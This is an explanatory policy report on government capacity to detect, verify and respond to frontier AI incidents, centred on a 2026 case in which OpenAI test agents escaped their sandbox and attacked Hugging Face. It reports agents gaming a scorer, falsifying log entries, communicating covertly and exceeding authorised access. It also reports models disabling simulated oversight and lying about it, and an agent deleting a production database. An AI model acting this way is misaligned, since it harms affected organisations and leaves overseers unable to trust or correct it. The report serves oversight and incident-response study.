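# What governments can and cannot do in a frontier AI incident

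## What is a frontier AI incident, and what does responding to one require?

A frontier AI incident is an event in which one of the most capable AI systems causes or nearly causes serious harm because it is misused, fails or acts outside its authorised scope. These systems are large general-purpose models built by a small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They increasingly work as agents, using software that lets them run programs, use the internet and carry out many-step tasks with little human involvement. Agents can therefore do damage directly, whereas older chatbots could mostly only give people bad advice.

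Governments have long experience of emergencies in which a private firm operates the thing that went wrong, such as an aircraft or a chemical plant. AI developers are unusual in how much they hold of what a response requires. The firm normally has the records of what the system did, the only authorised copies of the model and the engineers who know how to stop it. To find out what happened, end the danger and repair the damage, a government has to work through the firm or find a way to act without it.

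### Misuse, malfunction and loss of control

In a case of misuse, a person uses the system to do harm, for instance to help break into a bank. In a malfunction, the system does something that nobody intended, such as inventing a drug dose or corrupting a company's files. In a loss of control, human oversight no longer adequately constrains an autonomous AI system. To respond to misuse, police can look for the culprit, and closing the culprit's account may be enough to end it. An operator who discovers a malfunction can usually withdraw the system and correct it. After a loss of control, the usual corrections no longer work reliably, and someone may have to stop the system from outside.

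The line between malfunction and loss of control is blurred. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a consensus assessment by a large international group of experts, classes both loss of control and ordinary unreliability as malfunctions, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A United Nations panel of scientists separates the two by cause. In a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the panel contrasts a system that errs because it lacks knowledge with a capable system that consistently pursues a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions, which researchers call misalignment. Making a system more competent corrects the first problem but can worsen misalignment, because the system then pursues the wrong goal more effectively.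 Some cases also fall under two headings at once. For example, somebody might deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control, which is treated as a serious possibility in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### From scenarios to real incidents

Emergency planning for AI began with hypothetical cases. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US federal government could detect and respond to three scenarios. In the first, an AI system speeds up AI research until it escapes human control. In the second, a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful model, the numbers that let anyone with suitable hardware run it. In the third, users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The paper notes that the National Preparedness Report, the US government's review of its readiness for disasters, did not mention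 risks from AI. It recommends measures that are standard in other emergency services: a hotline with trained staff, a dedicated response unit, a clear division of work among agencies, and regular drills. It also acknowledges that its scenarios rest on assumptions about future AI that are plausible but far from certain.

Two 2025 reports narrowed the focus to loss of control. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that governments and companies lacked a common framework for recognising such an event and had no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), published in November, warned that without a usable definition officials might both raise false alarms and miss the early signs of a real crisis.

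In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In September, the UN Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said three conditions had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it declined to treat the uncertainty as evidence that such systems will stay controllable.

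### Three definitions and one deleted database

Somani and colleagues say control is lost when human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a stricter definition, which requires that the system operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. This definition explicitly excludes the unwanted behaviour that current systems already show.

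Stix and colleagues replace the single line with a scale of three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. To define these degrees, they read 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost. They set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, which is the highest economic threshold for a national-level event in a 2011 US government risk assessment, adjusted for inflation.

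The scale is more useful for planning than for deciding how to respond during an emergency, partly because nobody knows the total cost in the first hours. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios would cost around $30 billion, some twenty times the threshold, so the literature offered no cases near it. The graph also uses one cost estimate for both severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), so it cannot show the two varying independently.

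An example from the same work shows why the choice of definition matters. A coding agent deleted a company's entire production database despite instructions to change nothing. Under the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this is not a loss of control, because people regained control with little trouble. On Apollo's scale it would be a deviation. RAND's definition is open to argument here because, although oversight plainly failed, it is unclear whether the consequences were potentially catastrophic. The answer might differ if the database had belonged to a hospital network. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues conclude that the deletion meets that description. An official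 using the European text would therefore have a loss of control to investigate, while one using the international report would see a software accident that the company can resolve itself.

The definition of loss of control has also changed. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses. That phrase left it unclear whether a case would qualify if recovery was possible but extremely costly. The 2026 edition of the report includes such cases. The change matters to governments because a response can still help in these cases. Gruetzemacher (2026) bases the framework in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* on this distinction, arguing that governments need response plans for cases where regaining control is extremely costly, while only precautions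 taken beforehand can help where it is impossible.

Part of the trouble is that, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out, writers on the subject often do not explain what being in control would mean. As a result, they disagree about whether the events of July 2026 count as loss of control. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) lists them as loss of control incidents. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) objects that the models did as their operators had instructed, and that the failure lay with the people who switched off safeguards and did not properly isolate the test environment. The UN panel's finding that the agents pursued a goal nobody had assigned is hard to reconcile with the claim that the models followed instructions. The criticism of the people involved still holds, and the panel itself regards neglected basic security as the immediate lesson.

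Some researchers doubt that loss of control deserves much priority. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds such scenarios weakly plausible but still recommends monitoring, arguing that clearer concepts reduce both overreaction and inaction. It adds that government bodies have different remits. South Korea's AI Safety Institute covers loss of control, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the American government, concentrates on weapons of mass destruction and cybersecurity. The definition of an incident can therefore determine whether any agency treats an event as part of its remit.

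Apollo Research argues that each degree calls for its own legal obligations and operational response, which seems right. A duty to report can reasonably start at a low threshold, because reporting takes little effort and several small events may show a pattern. Shutting down a service that many people depend on needs a much higher threshold.

### Warning signs

An agency that waits for proof of lost control will probably act too late. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) points out that loss of control is fully observable only after it has happened, when people can no longer reliably contain the system or shut it down.

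Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrowed a method from intelligence work to get round this. Analysts write down in advance the behaviours that would precede a threat, then track which of them actually appear. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, the authors chose seven:

- scheming, or the covert pursuit of a misaligned goal behind an appearance of good behaviour
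- manipulation of vulnerable users or of the system's own operators
- deception, meaning the systematic production of false beliefs in people
- behaviour that helps the system avoid shutdown, correction or replacement
- acquisition of resources, such as restricted access or computing power, without authorisation
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues the wrong objective once it meets an unfamiliar situation
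- drift, a gradual weakening of safe behaviour over successive deployments

All seven signs had already appeared in experiments, research or products in use, according to the paper, which also concedes that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control did not yet exist. Its warning scale runs from 0 to 5. At level 0, nobody has observed any of the signs. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research settings, level 2 isolated incidents in deployed products, and level 3 consistent patterns across several deployments. Level 4 combines widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures do not work.

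The scale combines how often something happens with how bad it is, so a single grave event in an otherwise quiet year is hard to place. Researchers have also mostly studied the warning signs one at a time, as *A Behavioural Framework* observes, and do not know which combination would indicate that a system is approaching loss of control. For now, the list is much more useful to a ministry deciding how ready it ought to be than to the person on duty who must decide whether an emergency has begun. The institute also ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that these exposed a gap in knowledge about what a loss of control would involve.

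### What a response acts on

An AI system is software that runs on particular machines, and responders can act on only a few kinds of things. The weights are files that an operator can delete or lock away, but a thief can copy them without removing the originals. The servers that run the model are computers with specialised chips, and someone with access to them can switch them off. Credentials are the passwords and digital keys an agent uses to get into other systems, and their issuer can cancel them. Cloud accounts let a customer rent computing power from another company's data centre, and the provider can suspend them. Network links carry the agent's instructions and results, and whoever runs the network can block them.

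Which of these matters most depends on what the operator gave the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that an agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to obtain more machines or send out copies of weights that a customer service chatbot lacks. In February 2026, the report judged that models could not yet reliably complete key steps of copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers. Gruetzemacher considers what a system would need to survive at global scale, including electricity, factories and robots, so his containment measures range from isolating a single system to shutting down power.

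Running a model takes far less hardware than training it, which affects what a response can achieve. During training, the developer's computers pass a huge amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjust all its weights. By a common rule of thumb, this takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), while running the finished model takes about two per weight for each token it reads or writes.

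Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations. Producing one token takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations, so the computation used for training could instead generate 30 trillion tokens. At two bytes per weight, the model fills 200 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that server would need about sixty years to train the model, but it could run a copy immediately. The largest models need more than one such server, and a company serving millions of customers needs whole data centres, but running a single copy still takes only a tiny fraction of the hardware used to train the model.

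Closing the data centre where a model was trained does not affect copies elsewhere, and a thief can run a copy on rented machines that look like any other customer's. This is why Wasil and colleagues warned that a leak or theft of weights could significantly undermine the government's ability to respond. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights, and the developer cannot recall the copies or switch them off.

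### The steps of a response

Cybersecurity teams follow a standard cycle when an intruder gets into a network. The 2012 edition of the incident guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides it into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. Gruetzemacher maps the work on AI loss of control onto that cycle. A government outside the company concerned starts without the evidence, so it needs one further step, disclosure.

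| Step | What has to happen | Place in the NIST cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices that a system is causing harm or acting outside its authorised scope | Detection and analysis |
| Verification | Investigators check the developer's statements against evidence that the developer does not alone control | Detection and analysis |
| Disclosure | The developer reports the incident and hands over its records | No phase of its own |
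| Containment | Someone stops the system from acting or spreading further | Containment |
| Removal | Responders make sure that no working copy, stolen credential or hidden foothold remains | Eradication |
| Restoration | Operators bring interrupted services back safely | Recovery |

Real incidents will not follow this order. Verification usually depends on disclosure, and a responder may have to contain a system long before anyone has established what it did. Gruetzemacher argues that containment and removal should work even when detection and verification work badly, and he leaves detection and verification out of his framework. That is a large omission for a government, because it depends on the company most heavily for those two steps. Somani and colleagues found that detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited checking by independent evaluators.

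AI makes several stages of the cycle harder. Some incidents could unfold so fast that only an automatic cut-off, installed and authorised beforehand, would act in time. Copying also complicates removal. Gruetzemacher describes how a contained system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices that restart once responders relax their measures. Lifting containment before removal is complete therefore brings back the original danger.

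The least familiar difficulty is that the system under investigation may mislead the investigators. An ordinary computer virus may hide, but it does not answer questions about what it did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about having done so. Models also regularly recognise that they are being tested, and some behave differently when they do, which makes testing alone less reliable. The laboratory settings were contrived, and the models typically failed in basic ways or researchers caught them. After the incidents of summer 2026, however, Verma (2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies had moved quickly to lock systems down, but the ability to detect a loss of control still lagged behind what the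 systems can do.

### Authority, means and practice

A government controls one of these functions only if it has the legal authority and technical means to carry it out, and staff who have practised doing so in time. It must also be able to act without relying on the goodwill of the firm involved.

A valid order to close an oil refinery gives an inspector the legal authority to stop it, but not the means to do so safely. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that the inspector cannot just cut the power, because the plant holds material under pressure, at high temperature or in the middle of a reaction, and a careless stop can cause the accident that the order was meant to prevent. Operators have to follow a shutdown sequence that engineers designed in advance, and US safety rules require qualified people for the job. If the refinery's own crew refuses to help or has fled, an inspector who has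 neither access to the controls nor anyone who has rehearsed the sequence can do very little to enforce the order.

Other writers describe parts of the same test. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the capacity to intervene depends on whether people can observe the dangerous activity and identify its sources, whether those responsible have effective authority, and whether they can interrupt the relevant components while essential functions continue. Most of these conditions concern technical means. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also considers practice in its assessment of how well countries can respond to AI incidents. Its criteria include an emergency plan that covers AI, explicit arrangements for coordination between agencies, exercises with AI scenarios since 2024, and reviews after real events. It is fairly easy to establish from public records whether an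 exercise took place, but harder to find out whether the participants had the access they would need in a real emergency and whether they acted quickly enough.

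## Can a government check what a developer says about an incident?

When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were, and OpenAI did not know that its own were responsible. Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from OpenAI or from researchers it invited in and supplied with data. The main exception, and so the main independent check on OpenAI's account, is what Hugging Face recorded on its own machines.

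### How the breach came to light

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company had detected it earlier that week with AI software that sorts its security alerts. It had a log of more than 17,000 events and could tell that an autonomous system of AI agents was behind them, but not which model drove the agents or who was running them. It fixed the flaw, cancelled the stolen credentials and reported the matter to law enforcement.

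OpenAI acknowledged in its August technical report that it had seen parts of the problem much earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised inside the company's research systems, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal store of software packages. OpenAI took the store offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating with each other or why that mattered.

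The next day agents left their test environment again and reached the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI started a new investigation, and a day later OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. The staff asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the break-in, and had found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own inquiry. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the sequence from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference and picked out this exchange as the moment OpenAI found out it was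 responsible.

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This was accurate about the 19 July alert, but readers could easily have taken it to mean that OpenAI had caught the breach itself. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cited a Reuters report, based on people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed the hack only after the FBI knew of it. The dates in OpenAI's technical report are consistent with this, since Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement by 16 July, three days before the alert.

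Other parts of the account changed too. On 21 July OpenAI referred to a "pre-release model", but a week later it described the model as a research prototype that it had never intended to release. OpenAI first said that the models were trying to get the test answers, whereas the outside researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reported that OpenAI said on 25 September that it had at first treated the breach mainly as a security issue and now understood that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. By then, after a wider review of its models' activity, OpenAI had notified dozens of other organisations, including some that governments run.

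None of this shows that OpenAI lied. First accounts of complicated accidents are often wrong, and the company corrected several of these points itself. But a government that relied on the statement of 21 July would have started with a misleading idea of how the company found out, what the agents were trying to do and how many other organisations OpenAI's models had affected.

### The reports of 26 August

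Two accounts of the breach came out on 26 August. OpenAI wrote a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, wrote a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had asked the two research organisations for their analysis.

OpenAI's report covers what the agents did to computer systems, how its staff responded and what it planned to change. OpenAI had hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to help validate the main findings. It conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) put that point first.

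*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. Many had received tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. ExploitGym's designers estimate that this is true of 30 to 40% of its target programs. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer, shared what they learned, and attacked Hugging Face to find clues about how the scorer worked.

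The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The original plan was for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. The parties agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, and nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. The agreement left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the quality of the company's own investigation and its plans for repair. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out and did not confirm anything in it.

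OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their text, but it had agreed at the outset that they could describe the terms of their work. They state that, apart from redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One of those redactions covers details of how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, which the company withheld as intellectual property.

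Commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how to describe *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. One argued that no other industry would call the report independent, because OpenAI could cut what it disliked and decline to invite the same people next time. That commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. Another thought the team was far too small and the questions far too narrow. A third replied that OpenAI had at least let the investigators return when their first set of data was inadequate.

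The published findings include much that embarrasses OpenAI, which counts against the suspicion that it used its editing rights to protect its reputation. The scope is a more serious limitation, because the investigators had agreed not to examine what a government would most want to know: when the company's managers learned of the danger, whether its safeguards were adequate and whether its repairs would work. Air crash investigators also depend on the manufacturer's engineers and data, but the safety board decides what to investigate and publish.

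### The evidence an investigator needs

To establish independently what happened, an investigator would need access to the model, complete logs and the agents' messages to each other, as well as interviews with staff and the ability to rerun the event. OpenAI controlled nearly all of this.

Wijk and colleagues could not question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the breach. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible way to contain a model that had just attacked another company, but it also made a source of evidence unavailable. Anyone can still test the commercial version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would not behave in quite the same way, because OpenAI had switched off that model's usual cybersecurity safeguards for ExploitGym.

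The investigators could request logs but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and OpenAI assured them that it had removed nothing. To test whether the set was complete, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, although most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. This check is useful because if a company withheld some agents' transcripts, those agents' messages would have no visible sender. It would not reveal anything that OpenAI had left out of both the messages and the transcripts.

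An investigator with wider powers could compare OpenAI's logs with records that the company does not control. Hugging Face has a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents also used accounts on four other services, whose operators may have their own records.

Comparison is even more valuable because the agents had tampered with some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contained false entries about the commands that an agent had run or their results. All the examples that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot, and the agents' written reasoning suggested that the false entries were aimed at the automatic scorer rather than a human reader. The investigators could not rule out having missed subtler falsification. Logs are much stronger evidence if the developer stores a copy where the agents cannot reach it.

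The messages between agents were also on OpenAI's machines. On 20 July the company copied about 20 million entries from the place where the agents had set up their main message board. The investigators identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files among the 1.2 million entries that followed the agents' usual format. They examined the other 18.8 million only together with an OpenAI researcher, and concluded that these did not look like deliberate communication. Some agents had also passed files to each other through outside services and through Hugging Face itself, so collecting everything would require help from several companies.

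The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found them forthcoming, but had no power to make them answer. They also did not set out to question the managers about who had known what in June, because the company's own response was outside their remit.

Running the event again would be the best way to find out what caused it. An investigator could change one condition at a time, such as giving the agents only tasks they could complete, and see whether they still attacked. A rerun requires the model, the test environment, a lot of computing power and a facility secure enough to prevent another breach. OpenAI held the model and the environment, and METR and Redwood could not attempt a rerun without the main model. Their findings about causes therefore rest on reading what the agents wrote, which is good evidence of what happened but weaker evidence of what would have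 prevented it.

Even an agency with all of this material would struggle to read it, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Wijk and colleagues handed most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced well over a thousand pages, but they made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were examining. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. They still judged that in the time they had, the work would have been completely infeasible without AI.

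Hugging Face first tried to analyse its log with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone preparing one. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. A government that wants to investigate without the developer's help needs a capable model that it has tested in advance and can run on machines it controls.

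### What public authorities found out for themselves

On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of fourteen other US states wrote to OpenAI asking it to preserve eleven categories of material, including everything about the breach, the main model, earlier break-ins and any notes that agents had left for future versions of themselves. Their account of the facts came from press coverage and what OpenAI and Hugging Face had published.

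By then OpenAI had been repairing its systems for two weeks. After the alert of 19 July, its responders had wiped and reinstalled compromised machines and started to rebuild an entire cluster. Such work is urgent, but it can destroy evidence. OpenAI reported that it had preserved the storage of the software store on 5 July and some of the agents' files on the outside service later that month, and there is no sign that it lost anything important. But OpenAI itself decided what to keep. A request to preserve evidence is most useful in the first hours, but an authority that learns of incidents from the news will usually not know by then that there is anything to preserve.

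The Alabama Attorney General (2026) went further and on 20 August issued OpenAI a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents, with a deadline of 14 September. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* counted sixteen requests, including one for the name of every employee who had ever raised a safety concern about any model test. The state relied only on consumer-protection law, which lawmakers wrote to deal with deceptive trade practices. A subpoena can obtain internal records that METR and Redwood never saw, but the state would still need experts to interpret them.

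US Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry on 9 September. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reported that he gave the company until 1 October to answer sixteen detailed questions. His letter shows how much an official inquiry can depend on the developer's version of events. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) quotes his charge that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. METR and Redwood had not examined that question. The best public support for the charge is OpenAI's admission that its staff traced the activity to ExploitGym on 27 June and did not stop the run. OpenAI also reported that its leaders had not grasped the significance of the message board, but nobody outside the company has been able to check that claim.

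Other authorities received briefings. According to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, OpenAI had briefed the European Commission by 31 July, as had Anthropic, which had disclosed similar incidents of its own. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reported that the White House was following events and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had briefed members of Congress. Even a prompt and frank briefing gives officials only the developer's account, with no way to check it. None of these authorities appears to have published its own findings by early October 2026, though the FBI may know more than it has made public.

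### The state's own testers

The British and American governments both employ specialists who test advanced models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. CAISI, its American counterpart, is part of NIST, the standards institute. Both rely on developers for early access to models. CAISI's predecessor signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, covering tests of major new models before and after release.

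When OpenAI disclosed the breach, it cited an AISI evaluation in which models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain long, complicated cyber operations on simulated networks. A government with such results can judge whether a developer's account is technically plausible without taking the company's word for what its models can do. But it cannot learn from the results what a particular group of agents did between 8 and 13 July, or what the company's staff knew at the time. To find out, AISI would need the logs, messages and witnesses, and permission to test a model does not include a right to any of them.

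The main American arrangement for checking models before release is also voluntary. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", at the start of June 2026. It lets developers submit their most advanced models to national security agencies for review, but a company with something to hide can choose not to.

A review before release would probably have missed the July breach, even with full participation. OpenAI did not intend to release the main model, and the agents escaped during the company's own tests. Developers run their most capable systems internally for a time before deciding whether to sell them. If oversight begins only when a release is planned, the company alone oversees the systems during that time.

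### Ways to get an independent check

Governments and their advisers can choose from several other models, which differ mainly in who appoints the checker and whether the checker can start work during the incident.

| Arrangement | Status in October 2026 | Who appoints the checker | Use in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers whom the developer invites | Voluntary; OpenAI used it after the July breach | The developer, which also decides what data to provide | Limited: METR and Redwood reached their agreement nine days after OpenAI linked its agents to the breach |
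| Review under Executive Order 14409 | In force but voluntary | Federal agencies, if the developer submits a model | None, since it takes place before release |
| Evaluation under Article 92 of the EU AI Act | In force, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | The European Commission | Possible, but it begins with a formal request |
| Resident federal examiners | A proposal | The federal government | Good, since examiners would already be inside the company |

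The EU has the strongest legal power of the four. The European Commission runs the AI Office, which can evaluate general-purpose models, request information and measures from their developers and impose sanctions. Article 92 allows an evaluation when a developer has supplied insufficient information, or when the office wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. The Commission can request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts. It can fine a developer that refuses. On paper, these powers provide the model access that METR and Redwood lacked.

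The Commission's power to evaluate models may not cover every model involved in the breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the Act's duties for the most capable models begin when a company places the model on the market, and that by OpenAI's account the main model in the breach had not reached the market. The case for excluding a model is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. By OpenAI's account, agents running on Sol executed code on one of Hugging Face's servers. The Commission therefore seems to have firmer grounds to evaluate Sol than the main model, even though Sol played a smaller part.

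The Commission has only begun to send AI developers requests for information about security. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* cautions that the requests are not findings against anyone. The Commission's AI Office also has to learn of an incident before it can investigate. In a separate case, OpenAI agents took over a German wiki, and OpenAI later filed an incident report with the Commission. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers discovered the takeover, which neither OpenAI nor the AI Office had noticed.

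Regular audits are another way to check a developer's claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), whose contributors come from universities, think tanks and testing organisations, starts from the problem that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. An auditor who visited OpenAI in the spring might have asked whether warnings from the monitoring team reached people with the authority to stop a test. In June the warnings did not reach those people, or not in a form they understood. Scheduled audits are too slow to establish what an escaped agent is doing today, but they can make sure beforehand that the company keeps the logs an emergency investigator will need. Much depends on who hires the auditor, since a firm that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to avoid losing the contract.

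The fastest way to check a developer's claims would be to have government staff permanently inside the company. ARI, a US advocacy group, describes how this might work in a scenario about an imaginary developer. Resident federal examiners follow each model during development. The developer gives formal notice 45 days before it intends to use a new model internally, but by then the examiners have known about the model for months. A separate team from a national laboratory then tests the model. Its members specialise in one type of risk and examine it at every developer covered by the scheme, so they can compare companies, which no single company can do.

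This would deal with much of what went wrong in July. Examiners would have known about an unreleased model and which staff to question, and could have asked for the logs on 27 June, when the alert came in. People who work inside a company for years may come to share its outlook, as critics have long said of resident bank examiners, but the separate testing team is a partial safeguard. The scheme would also cost more than an occasional audit. The government would have to recruit people whom AI companies pay very well, which is why ARI's scenario gives the laboratory special powers over hiring and pay.

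### Records and measurements

Sceptics can object that a government has nothing to check a developer's account against, because there is no agreed way to measure loss of control. Experts still disagree about what the term means. The available tests are also immature. The impossible tasks in one of them, ExploitGym, helped to produce the behaviour that led to the breach. A government that based an official evaluation on such tests might be falsely reassured or might condemn a system unfairly.

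The objection is strong when a government wants to know how a system will behave in future, but much weaker when it wants to know what has already happened. Investigators can use dated logs, messages and witnesses to establish when agents left their test environment, which machines they entered and when the staff found out. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed most of the attack this way without scoring the main model on any test. METR has called for companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the investigation (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants the law to require companies to publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents did.

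A government cannot answer every question about an incident from records. After the breach, OpenAI created a test of how readily a model attacks computer infrastructure during ExploitGym. It reported that the tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and instructions that ordinary ChatGPT users get. If that is right, the risk to customers was much lower than the breach suggests, and a government might reasonably let OpenAI's commercial services continue while it investigated the research systems. Officials could not confirm the figure from the July logs, and would need the model, the test and people able to run it safely.

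## Can a government make a developer report an incident and hand over the evidence?

Officials can get a developer's records through two kinds of legal power. A standing duty to report requires a company to notify the authorities whenever a defined event happens, even if nobody outside the company has noticed it. A power to demand records lets an authority order the company to hand over material about something the authority already knows or suspects. Regulators, prosecutors and parliamentary committees have long used the second power, and routinely demand papers from companies in other industries.

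A power to demand records is of little use if the government doesn't know an incident has happened. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The government learned of the breach in September, when OpenAI sent an email. Until then, it would have had no reason to demand OpenAI's files, even with an unlimited right to them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach might not have come to light if OpenAI had not disclosed it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

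A duty to report is limited in a different way, because the company need only send what the law asks for. California requires only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. That is enough to alert an authority but not to establish what happened, so the authority also needs the power to demand records.

Lawmakers had some warning that they would need the power to require both incident reports and evidence. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called it an open secret that AI developers had long expected an incident like the Hugging Face breach. California's reporting law had been in force for six months when the breach happened.

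### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

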